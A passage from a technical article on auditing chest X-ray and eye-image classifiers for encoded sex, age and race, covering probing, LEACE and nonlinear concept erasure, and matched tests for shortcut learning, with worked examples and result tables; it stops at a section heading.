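A hospital could not reasonably choose a margin under which these attributes would count as absent. RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert, so its figures may be somewhat high, but the AUC for sex was also 1.00 on a second collection, NIH ChestX-ray14. Some of the information about these attributes may come with the diagnosis, and none of these figures shows that the information affects decisions.

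Askari and Golnari used equivalence tests for a different question, whether patients whose demographics are easier to read are also easier to identify as members of a classifier's training set. They called an association equivalent to zero if the 95% interval for the correlation, adjusted for other patient characteristics, lay within ±0.1 and the upper end of the interval for ΔR² was below 0.01. ΔR² is the additional share of variation in vulnerability to identification that demographic encoding explains.

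The two margins roughly agree, since a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variation. The 95% interval is also stricter than the usual 90%, but Askari and Golnari give no practical grounds for treating 1% as negligible. On CheXpert, all 72 associations passed. On the NIH images, 22 of 28 met the condition on the correlation, and in the other six, stronger encoding of age went with lower vulnerability. For those six, they claim only that encoding didn't increase the risk. These results concern a link between two risks, so they aren't evidence that the encoders lack demographic information.

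The team also tried to remove age, race and sex from the activations with LEACE, a concept-erasure method that targets what linear probes can read. They then trained new linear probes and small neural networks on the edited activations.

| Encoder and attribute | Linear, before | Linear, after | Neural network, before | Neural network, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, age | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.820 | 0.561 |
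| BiomedCLIP, race | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO, age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |
| RAD-DINO, race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

For RAD-DINO, the neural network could still predict sex almost perfectly. An auditor using only linear probes for race would have measured 0.541 and might have concluded that race was absent, while the neural network reached 0.666. The linear "before" figures differ from those in the previous table by up to about 0.03 because the team trained and scored the two sets of linear probes differently. An auditor who sets a margin narrower than that also needs to specify the details of the probe in advance.

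Askari and Golnari fitted the erasure on every patient's records, including those they later used for testing. If anything, this should make the erasure look more thorough than it would be on new patients, which makes the information that remained more striking. It may also explain why one linear AUC was only 0.442. Once erasure has made the groups' averages nearly equal across the whole sample, any difference left among the training patients tends to be reversed among the test patients, so the probe learns the wrong direction. An AUC of 0.442 is therefore no better evidence that the attribute is absent than an AUC of 0.5.

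### When a probe merges two internal states

More patients reduce sampling error, but they can't restore information that a particular probe discards. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states this limit formally. Let φ(x) be the network's internal state for input x, and let p be a probe that reads it. For two inputs x₁ and x₂:

- If p(φ(x₁)) ≠ p(φ(x₂)), then φ(x₁) ≠ φ(x₂).
- If p(φ(x₁)) = p(φ(x₂)), the internal states may or may not be the same, whenever p gives the same output for two different states that the network can produce.

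The first statement holds because a function can't give two outputs for one input, so a difference in the probe's output must come from a difference in the internal state. The second holds because many functions give the same output for different inputs. In the two-unit example, a probe that reads only the first unit returns 1 for both the state (1, 1), which belongs to a woman, and the state (1, −1), which belongs to a man. Its output therefore can't show that the network's internal states for these patients differ.

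The result requires the internal state to be a fixed function of the input and the probe's output to depend only on that state. If either involves randomness, the random numbers have to count as part of the input. The result does not require normal distributions, a linear probe or a dishonest developer.

Almost every probe an auditor would use merges different activation states. A probe for sex, for example, turns 1,024 activations into one score, so a huge number of different states share each score. Averaging a unit's activation map over the image merges states before the probe is applied.

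The exception is a probe that gives a different output for every internal state the network can produce, so that equal outputs prove equal states. A full copy of the activations meets this condition, as does any reversible transformation of them, or a complete table of states when there are few enough to list. For example, if the "state" is just the classifier's 14 yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possibilities, and an auditor can record which one occurred. For the whole last layer, the auditor would have to compare the full activations, and the proof would cover only that layer and the pairs of inputs compared.

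Mahran's result is about telling two inputs apart, which doesn't show that an attribute is encoded. Almost any two X-rays produce different activations, even two of the same woman. To show that sex is encoded, the auditor still needs many patients and a difference in activations between men and women that holds for new patients. To show that sex is strictly absent by comparing activations, the auditor would need pairs of X-rays that differ only in the patient's sex, and identical activations for every pair in the range the claim covers.

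## Removing the attribute, and what removal guarantees

If a classifier's activations fail these tests, its developer may add a step that erases information about sex from them and cite a theorem as proof that the erasure worked. The usual choice is LEACE, which Askari and Golnari used on three encoders. Its theorem is correct, but it covers only linear predictors and only the data used to fit the erasure.

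### The theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that the groups defined by an attribute have equal average activations if and only if no linear predictor of that attribute beats the best constant guess under any convex loss.

One direction takes a single step. A linear predictor gives a patient the score b + w·h, where w·h is a weighted sum of the activations. Let ℓ(s, z) be the loss for giving score s to a patient of sex z. If ℓ is convex, the average loss over several scores is at least the loss at their average score, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Within each sex, therefore,

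average loss ≥ ℓ(b + w·E[H ∣ Z = z], z) = ℓ(b + w·E[H], z)

The equality holds because both sexes have the same average activations. The right-hand side is the loss from giving every patient the same score, b + w·E[H], so the linear predictor can't do better than a constant. For example, if two women score 0.9 and 0.1 and the correct score is 1, the average squared error is 0.41. Giving both of them 0.5 lowers it to 0.25.

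Conversely, suppose a constant guess is optimal under logistic loss. Moving any weight slightly away from zero then can't reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss in every weight is zero. The slope for each unit's weight is minus the covariance between that unit's activation and sex, which is zero only if the unit's average activation is the same for both sexes.

Belrose and colleagues add that every linear classifier then satisfies statistical parity, another name for demographic parity. This holds for average scores but not for decisions made with a cut-off, as the earlier example of four women and four men showed.

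### LEACE in two dimensions

Many transformations make the averages equal. Among those that use only weighted sums and constants, LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. LEACE subtracts the average, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and uses P to keep only the direction that separates women from men. It then undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from h. With one binary attribute and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to

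r(h) = h − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where d is the women's average minus the men's.

Take the earlier two-unit layer, in which an enlarged heart adds (2, 1) to the activations and being female adds (1, 2). If the four kinds of patient are equally common, μ is (1.5, 1.5), d is (1, 2), and Σ has 1.25 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The formula becomes

r(h) = h − (1, 2) × [(2h₂ − h₁)/3 − 0.5]

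The fraction is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, so LEACE subtracts half of (1, 2) from the women and adds the same amount to the men. All patients with normal hearts end up at (0.5, 1) and all those with enlarged hearts at (2.5, 2). Sex no longer affects a patient's position, and the effect of the heart is unchanged. A perpendicular projection that removed the direction d would also equalise the averages for women and men, but with an average squared change of 2.05 instead of 1.25.

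The result is worse if the disease is more common in one sex. Suppose three of four men and one of four women have enlarged hearts. The group averages then differ only in the second unit, and LEACE replaces that unit's value with 0.5h₁ + 0.75.

| Patient | Number | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, normal heart | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0.75) |
| Man, enlarged heart | 3 | (2, 1) | (2, 1.75) |
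| Woman, normal heart | 3 | (1, 2) | (1, 1.25) |
| Woman, enlarged heart | 1 | (3, 3) | (3, 2.25) |

Both sexes now average (1.5, 1.5), so the theorem applies. But the first unit's value is even for every man and odd for every woman, so anyone who checks whether it is even or odd can still identify each patient's sex.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear rules such as "odd means female." Belrose and colleagues suggest that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary in deep networks, because networks seem to store concepts in linear subspaces. The evidence is against relying on this for sex in chest X-rays, since Askari and Golnari's neural network could still predict sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's activations after LEACE.

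A later layer can also make the attribute linearly readable again. In the table, the next layer needs only three ordinary units:

max(0, h₁) − 2 × max(0, h₁ − 1) + 2 × max(0, h₁ − 2)

This sum is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE to each layer in turn. In language models, attention heads can also recover the removed attribute. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, edited only the final layer because later attention partly undid earlier edits.

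The hospital's developer could avoid this problem by erasing sex from the last layer, since each of the 14 disease scores is a weighted sum of that layer's values. On the fitting data, each score would then have the same average for women and men before the network converts it to a number between 0 and 1. This guarantee covers the classifier's output, but the shares of women and men scoring above the threshold could still differ.

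New patients are a further gap, because LEACE has to estimate the averages and covariances from a sample. He and colleagues give a rough upper reference for the AUC that the leftover difference allows a linear predictor on new data:

AUC ≈ Φ(√[(D − 1) / (2np(1 − p))])

D is the number of units, n the number of patients used to fit the erasure, and p the share who are women. The estimate assumes normally distributed groups and an original difference that is large compared with the sampling error. With 1,024 units and half the patients women, the estimate is 0.67 for 10,000 patients and 0.56 for 100,000. A real probe would do worse, since it would have to find the leftover direction from its own data.

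### Why an AUC of 0.5 can be worthless

A developer might train a linear probe on the erased activations and report an AUC of 0.5. This result is guaranteed if the probe is trained and scored on the same data used to fit LEACE. Under a strictly convex loss such as the logistic, the best linear probe gives every patient the same score, so every woman–man pair is a tie, each tie counts as half, and the AUC is exactly 0.5. The AUC would also be 0.5 for the table above, even though the first unit reveals everyone's sex. The test can catch a programming error, but it is not evidence that sex is absent.

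He and colleagues showed this on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces labelled with 40 attributes. They chose 85 pairs of attributes, treated one of each pair as the task and the other as sensitive, and erased the sensitive one from the activations of four image networks. Linear probes scored on the fitting data had an AUC of exactly 0.5 in every case. On photographs of new people, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image network, and small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

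### What the diagnosis already reveals

Even a correctly run probe on new patients can mislead, because it may predict sex from the diagnosis alone, which is called imputation. He et al. distinguish this from conditional leakage, which is what the activations reveal about the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis.

The earlier ceiling for imputation, 1/2 + |β|/2, follows from comparing pairs. Let π₁ be the share of women who have the disease and π₀ the share of men who do, so that β = π₁ − π₀. If a guesser scores patients by diagnosis alone, a random woman outranks a random man with probability π₁(1 − π₀), and the man outranks her with probability π₀(1 − π₁). All other pairs are ties. The AUC is therefore 1/2 + β/2, which is 1/2 plus half the difference between these probabilities. If β is negative, the guesser reverses the scores.

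In the table, β is −0.5 and the ceiling is 0.75. After LEACE, no linear score of the activations has an AUC for sex above 0.56, so an auditor who compared a linear probe with the ceiling would find nothing wrong. But among patients with enlarged hearts, the first unit is 3 for the woman and 2 for every man, so its AUC for sex in that group is 1.

This leak isn't a defect of LEACE in particular. Suppose a linear score averages g₁ for ill patients and g₀ for healthy ones, with no difference between the sexes once the diagnosis is known. The average is then g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀) for women and g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀) for men, so the sexes differ by

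β(g₁ − g₀)

Linear guardedness over the whole population requires this to be zero. If the disease is more common in one sex, β isn't zero, so g₁ must equal g₀ and the score no longer separates ill from healthy patients on average. A useful linear score must therefore differ between the sexes, either overall or within a diagnosis.

Erasing the overall difference also reduces accuracy for particular patients. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have a disease, and a linear score separates ill from healthy patients of the same sex with an AUC of 0.90. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread and erasure preserves the within-sex AUCs, He and colleagues' formula predicts an AUC of 0.85 for ill men against healthy women and 0.94 for ill women against healthy men. LEACE has to lower men's scores relative to women's to equalise the averages, which makes illness in men harder to detect.

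Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE or TC-LEACE, removes the differences between groups within each diagnosis. Fitting it requires both labels, but it then applies the same transformation to every patient without using their diagnosis. In the table, it moves all patients with normal hearts to (0.75, 1.5) and all patients with enlarged hearts to (2.25, 1.5). The activations then contain information about a patient's sex only through the diagnosis.

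He and colleagues compared the two methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so the ceiling for imputation was 0.886. The table gives AUCs on new patients for RAD-DINO's activations.

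| What the predictor detects | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the AUC for chest tubes was 0.804, which was below the ceiling, so an auditor who used only the comparison with the diagnosis would have judged the activations safe. The second row shows that they still contained information about treatment history. An auditor who looked only at the first row would also have concluded that TC-LEACE leaked more than LEACE, although the two leaked almost equally within each diagnosis and TC-LEACE kept far more of the linear signal for the disease. The within-diagnosis figures are somewhat uncertain because each test set had only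 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

A simpler method subtracts the overall average difference between patients with and without tubes from every patient with a tube. This made the leak worse. In BiomedCLIP, it raised the within-diagnosis AUC from 0.803 to 0.946. The overall difference included the effect of a collapsed lung, so subtracting it only from patients with tubes created a new difference between the two groups.

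On CelebA, LEACE left 91.5–97.3% of the predictors' within-label advantage over chance. But the gap between the overall and within-label AUCs averaged only about 0.003, because most of the attribute pairs were weakly associated. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the task loss from cross-group comparisons, but over all 85 pairs its benefit wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For conditions about equally common in both sexes, the choice between LEACE and TC-LEACE should therefore matter little to the hospital, and nonlinear leakage is the larger concern.

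### Erasing nonlinear information

Several newer methods aim for full independence between the activations and the attribute, and they can remove much more information about the attribute than LEACE does. They still face the conflict described above. He et al. prove that if activations are fully independent of sex but carry information about a disease that is more common in one sex, they must also carry information about sex among patients with the same diagnosis.

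Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection onto fewer dimensions that makes the two groups' whole distributions match. They measure the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are the projected activations of two random women, and b and b′ are those of two random men. The kernel k is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. With this kernel, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. The method assumes that all information about the attribute lies in a linear subspace that the projection can remove. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

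Obliviator, which Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) present in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trains a neural network to transform the activations. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between functions of one variable and functions of another. With suitable functions, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. Writing R for the transformed activations, the objective is roughly to minimise

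HSIC(R, Z) − τ × HSIC(R, H)

so that R loses its dependence on the attribute but keeps its dependence on the original activations. If task labels are available, a further term preserves information about them. After each round of training, Obliviator selects directions that carry the information to be kept and show no measured dependence on the attribute, then trains again. It assumes that any dependence is smooth enough to estimate from a finite sample.

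Simai and colleagues kept HSIC for erasure but replaced the term for preservation. Their encoder produces R, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from R and the attribute together:

loss = average ‖H − decoder(R, Z)‖² + λ × HSIC(R, Z)

Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, R doesn't need to contain it. The method's theorem is weaker than the phrase "perfect nonlinear guardedness" suggests. It shows that if R is exactly independent of the attribute and the decoder makes no errors, then R keeps as much information as any representation independent of the attribute could. Because the theorem assumes independence, it can't show that training achieved it, and Simai and colleagues state that it doesn't cover the training procedure. They also assume that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is false if the attribute is sex and a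 relevant disease is more common in one sex.

All three teams tested their methods on *Bias in Bios*, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and 28 occupations. The table shows how accurately nonlinear predictors recovered each label from the activations of the language model BERT. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time.

| Erasure | Gender | Occupation |
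|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 150 of 768 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger. The rest come from Simai and colleagues, who used a different probe and reported the best of five training runs for each method. The newest method clearly has the best trade-off in its own comparison, but a typical run may do worse than the one reported.

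The loss of accuracy also varies with the data and the model. On a collection of tweets, race, inferred from dialect, could still be predicted with 57.2% accuracy after density matching, and sentiment with 70.2%. Two older methods removed more information about race, lowering accuracy to 53.7%, and kept more about sentiment, at 73.9%. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from the biographies reduced accuracy on occupation only slightly when they used a larger language model, DeepSeek, and gave Obliviator the occupation labels. They conclude that the trade-off partly reflects how a particular model mixes concepts.

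None of these results establishes independence. Simai and colleagues tested for it directly by comparing the HSIC between R and race with its value after shuffling the race labels. On two tasks that used tweets, they repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each size.

| Tweets per sample | Mention task: tests that found dependence | Sentiment task: tests that found dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
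| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Chance alone would produce about one positive result in 20. The erasure therefore left a weak dependence that a developer who tested only 1,000 tweets would have missed. The result also depended on the choice of probe, since on the mention task a neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour probe reached 57.3%.

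### Removed or only hidden

An edit can also make an attribute harder to detect without removing the information about it. Simai and colleagues tested MiMiC, a method that gives one group's activations the same average and covariance as another's, on a language model's activations for toxic and non-toxic prompts. New probes detected toxicity in the edited activations with 71.3% accuracy. When the team reversed the edit mathematically, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for the original activations.

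Research on unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a language model by changing its weights, supports the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested hide knowledge instead of removing it. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, report that adversarial prompts or further training can often recover the deleted knowledge. They suspect this is partly because existing methods overlook the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. This evidence concerns facts in language models, so it applies only indirectly to sex in an X-ray classifier.

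An erasure step such as LEACE changes a layer's activations but not the weights that produced them, so sex remains as easy to read just before the step as it was in the original classifier. If the developer claims that sex has been removed from the whole network, the auditor should probe those earlier activations directly too.

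## Testing whether decisions depend on the attribute

A network can encode an attribute that doesn't affect its decisions. Race in chest X-rays is the best-studied case. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race from chest X-rays. The networks did as well on patients with no disease finding as on all patients (AUCs of 0.949 and 0.940 for Black patients), while predicting race from patients' diagnoses alone gave an AUC of at most 0.61. Disease therefore doesn't explain how networks predict race from X-rays, but these experiments didn't test whether networks' diagnoses depend on race.

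### Whether diagnostic networks exploit race or sex

A successful probe can't show that a network uses race, so Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) also compared error rates between racial groups in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. On the public collection MIMIC-CXR, their network wrongly assigned the label "no finding" to 25% of Black patients' X-rays that did show a finding, and to 19% of White patients'. When the team resampled the test set so that the racial groups had equal sizes, similar ages and equal rates of disease, these false-positive rates became 21% and 20%.

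Most of that gap therefore came from the make-up of the test set. For fluid around the lungs, however, resampling barely narrowed the gap. The false positive rates were 15% for Black patients and 22% for White patients before resampling, and 16% and 22% after. Training the network on a different collection left the gaps much the same, which Glocker and colleagues take as a further sign that the test data cause them. That evidence is weaker, since two American collections could teach a network the same association.

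In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (March 2026), Sutariya and Petersen tried to make race harder to read from the activations of disease detectors. They cropped X-rays to the lungs, masked the area outside the lungs, or adjusted the contrast, then trained detectors on the results and probed their activations for race. The table gives AUCs on CheXpert, which they did not use for training.

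| Preprocessing | Race | Disease | Average gap in disease AUC between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Contrast adjustment | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce "racial shortcut learning", meaning reliance on race as a stand-in for signs of disease. Their results support only the claim that cropping made race somewhat harder to read in a second collection. On MIMIC-CXR, cropping didn't lower the AUC for race. Masking reduced the encoding of race most but left the gap between races unchanged, while contrast adjustment narrowed the gap without reducing encoding.

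Networks can learn to use an attribute that correlates with the label in the training data. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, with the disease over-represented in one sex, then tested them on data with the opposite imbalance. Accuracy clearly fell. It fell less in a similar experiment with race, for which the team had few Black participants and could create only a milder imbalance.

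Achara and colleagues also ranked brain regions by their importance to three networks: one trained on the imbalanced data, one trained on ordinary data, and one that predicted sex. They subtracted the ordinary network's ranks from those of the other two and correlated the differences. For one type of network, the correlations in two experiments on sex were 0.85 and 0.59. Subtracting the same ranks from two unrelated rankings produces a correlation of about 0.5, so 0.59 is only slightly higher than unrelated rankings would give. A permutation test that allowed for this was significant in only one of the two experiments. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) have since developed the comparison into a general audit method and applied it to sex in chest X-rays.

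Researchers disagree about whether stronger encoding makes exploitation more likely. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang et al., 2024) found demographic information in networks that detect disease in X-rays, eye photographs and skin images, and Yang and colleagues argue that encoding leads to fairness gaps. Sharma found no such pattern. On PAPILA, a collection of eye photographs, the image network DINOv2 encoded less about age than the retinal network RETFound, but erasing age and sex lowered the AUC for glaucoma more with DINOv2 (by 0.090) than with RETFound (by 0.057).

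Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) proposed a more direct test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They train versions of a model that encode the attribute more or less strongly, and check whether fairness changes consistently with the strength of encoding. This test varies the suspected cause instead of only observing it, and it allows for attributes that have a real biological link to disease. But it requires retraining the whole model, so it tests the developer's training method more than the particular classifier the hospital received.

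### Equal ranking, unequal errors

A classifier can rank patients equally well in every group and still make different errors in each group. Suppose two healthy patients in group A score 0.1 and 0.3, and two ill ones score 0.4 and 0.6. In group B, every score is 0.2 higher. Within each group, every ill patient scores higher than every healthy one, so the AUC is 1 in both. But with a threshold of 0.45, the classifier misses one of the two ill patients in group A and wrongly flags one of the two healthy patients in group B.

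Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine public encoders (*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, 2026). Each classifier had one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of positive cases in validation data. The table compares racial groups within each of the two hospitals that recorded race.

| Hospital data | Classifiers with a significant difference in AUC | Classifiers with a significant difference in false positive rate | Median difference in false positive rate |
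|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 12 percentage points |
| CheXpert | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 6 percentage points |

Groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed findings. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the classifiers typically flagged 13% of X-rays without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients. They detected 50% of real findings for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients.

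The zeros in the table don't establish that ranking is equal. In MIMIC-CXR, the median difference in AUC was 0.060, but a difference typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. The evidence for differences in false positives is much stronger. In 88 of the 117 classifiers, these differences remained significant when the team compared patients of similar age, at the same hospital, with the same X-ray view.

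This is strong evidence that errors differ by race, but not that the classifiers use race. The groups' illnesses could differ in severity or in how doctors label them. Classifiers built on an encoder with random weights showed a median difference of 9.3 percentage points, about the same as those built on public encoders. Training encoders on racially balanced data didn't reduce the difference.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test such a correction. A separate threshold for each race could equalise the errors, but it would make the decision depend explicitly on race, which the hospital may have wanted to avoid.

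### What a loss after erasure can mean

To find out whether the attribute itself contributes to a diagnosis, an auditor can remove it from the activations and measure what is lost. Sharma's version for sex and age has four steps:

1. Using the training patients, subtract the men's average activations from the women's to get a direction for sex. Do the same for patients aged 60 or over and younger patients to get a direction for age.
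2. Remove the part of every patient's activations that lies along either direction. For a single direction d of length 1, the result is h − (d·h)d.
3. Train a new linear disease classifier on what remains.
4. On patients not used for training, compute Δ = AUC after erasure − AUC before. A negative value is a loss.

The third step uses a new classifier, so Δ can be about zero even when the decisions of the hospital's product depend on sex. This can happen if the original final layer gives weight to sex but sex doesn't help to predict disease in the test data, because a new layer can then do equally well without it. The auditor should therefore also run the original final layer on the erased activations and count how many decisions change.

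A loss of performance when age is erased is also ambiguous. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, the point where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The classifier may treat old-looking eyes as diseased, which Sharma calls a shortcut. Or the signs of glaucoma may resemble the signs of ageing, which Sharma calls an overlap, so that erasing age also erases evidence of disease.

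As an example, a direction in the activations might be either 0 or 1 for each patient. In the shortcut case, it is 1 for older patients, who make up 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. In the overlap case, it is 1 for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients at every age. In both cases, the direction has an AUC of 0.8 for the disease, and erasing it reduces the AUC to 0.5. But if the auditor compares ill and healthy patients of the same age, the direction's AUC falls to 0.5 in the shortcut case and stays at 0.8 in the overlap case.

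### Matching patients by age and sex

Sharma's matched test, published in November 2026, builds on this difference:

1. Take the ill patients in random order. Pair each with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age is within two years, using each healthy patient only once.
2. Train and test the disease classifier on these pairs alone, with and without erasure. The change in AUC is the matched cost Δ_M.
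3. Shuffle the ages and sexes among the matched patients, build new directions from the false values, erase those, and measure the cost. Do this 20 times.
4. Subtract the average shuffled cost from the matched cost.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with 20 random matchings and average the results.

For one matching, the result of the fourth step is the excess cost:

E = Δ_M − (1/20) × (sum of the 20 shuffled costs)

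The shuffled baseline is necessary because removing any two directions can lower accuracy. In an early layer of one network, erasing age and sex lowered the AUC for detecting an enlarged heart by 0.0232 among age-matched patients. Erasing shuffled values lowered it by 0.0236, so the loss was not specific to age or sex.

A clearly negative excess suggests an overlap. Sharma requires an average excess of −0.001 or lower, with at least 18 of the 20 matchings negative. The verdict is a shortcut if erasure causes a significant loss among all patients and either the average excess is zero or positive or at most 10 matchings are negative. Because the matchings reuse many of the same patients, 18 out of 20 is a sign of stability, not a significance level.

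Sharma tested the method on cases with known answers. In one, Sharma chose younger healthy patients for comparison, which widened the age gap between ill and healthy patients from 5.3 to 9.3 years. In others, Sharma introduced an overlap by moving ill patients' activations along the age direction by a fraction of a standard deviation.

| Case | Change in AUC, all patients | Excess after matching |
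|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, random comparison patients | −0.030 | −0.006 |
| Glaucoma, younger comparison patients | −0.058 | −0.005 |
| Glaucoma, planted overlap of 0.25 | −0.081 | −0.004 |
| Glaucoma, planted overlap of 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.007 |
| Enlarged heart, planted overlap of 0.25 | −0.048 | −0.010 |
| Enlarged heart, planted overlap of 0.5 | −0.075 | −0.024 |

The extra age gap nearly doubled the ordinary loss but left the excess almost unchanged, as it should. The test also responded to the planted overlaps but greatly underestimated them because the retrained classifier could rebuild much of the erased signal from related directions. The test completely missed another kind of planted overlap, probably for the same reason.

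False alarms limit how small an overlap the test can detect. Sharma created artificial diseases that depended on true age, with no overlap. The test falsely reported an overlap in none of six attempts with RETFound's activations, but in three of six with DINOv2's. The false excesses reached about 0.005, so Sharma treats this as the test's resolution and doesn't count anything smaller as an overlap. That threshold may be slightly too low, because the false excess was 0.0061 when Sharma tightened the age match to one year in one of these cases.

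The real audit covered six encoders. ODIR-5K, like PAPILA, is a collection of eye photographs, and the chest X-rays came from NIH ChestX-ray14. Each range in the table covers three encoders.

| Disease and data | Change in AUC, all patients | Excess, matched by age | Excess, matched by age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | −0.022 to −0.008 | −0.008 to +0.001 | −0.0009 to +0.0005 |
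| Glaucoma, PAPILA | −0.090 to −0.032 | +0.003 to +0.017 | Not tested |
| Enlarged heart, chest X-rays | −0.026 to −0.016 | −0.008 to −0.002 | −0.0002 to +0.0005 |
| Fluid around the lungs, chest X-rays | −0.022 to −0.013 | −0.0004 to +0.0003 | −0.0004 to +0.0004 |

Erasure lowered the AUC in all 12 combinations of disease and encoder. When Sharma matched by age alone, an excess remained for enlarged hearts, and an auditor could have mistaken this excess for biology. It disappeared when Sharma also matched by sex, so the classifiers had apparently been using sex. PAPILA had only 79 pairs, too few to match by sex as well.

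Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 losses. For the chest X-rays, this is good evidence that linear classifiers trained on these encoders benefit from information about age and sex. The evidence that there is no overlap is weaker, because the test understates overlaps and can't detect small ones. The matching also didn't control for the scanner or the hospital site. The chest X-ray data had no race labels, so the results can't show whether such classifiers use race.

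Sharma presents cataracts as an age-related disease without a shortcut, but this verdict is harder to follow. Erasure lowered the AUC by 0.010 to 0.012 among all patients, and the loss disappeared after age matching. The same pattern counted as a shortcut for glaucoma in PAPILA. The networks reached an AUC of about 0.96 on age-matched eyes, so they had plenty of evidence for cataracts besides age, but they may also have used age.

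The audit also shows that it is difficult to judge from individual units or features whether a classifier uses an attribute. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder on RETFound's activations and listed the 20 features that best predicted glaucoma. Seven of these were also among the 20 that best predicted age, compared with at most 0.3 expected by chance. An auditor could easily have inferred from these features an overlap between glaucoma and ageing that the matched test didn't detect.

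### An audit from scores alone

If the auditor can see only the classifier's scores, Sharma offers two simpler measures:

ρ = rank correlation between score and age among healthy patients

D = AUC among all patients − AUC among matched patients

A positive ρ means older healthy patients tend to get higher disease scores. A positive D means the classifier separates ill from healthy patients less well when the patients are similar in age. For sex, the auditor could compare the scores of healthy women and healthy men of similar ages.

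In PAPILA, where the healthy patients were younger than the ill ones, ρ was 0.26 to 0.30. In ODIR-5K, where age was less strongly associated with glaucoma, it was only 0.07 to 0.11. For the chest X-ray classifiers, it was 0.16 to 0.27.

These measures can't show whether a classifier uses age as a shortcut or responds to features that ageing and glaucoma have in common. If ageing changes a healthy optic disc in the way glaucoma does, a classifier that responds only to the disc will still give older healthy patients higher scores. The measures are still useful for monitoring a classifier after an update. When Sharma trained part of RETFound further on PAPILA, ρ rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, and D rose from 0.04 to about 0.10. The AUC stayed at about 0.83, so a hospital that checked only AUC would have missed the growing dependence on age.

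### Changing one concept in an image

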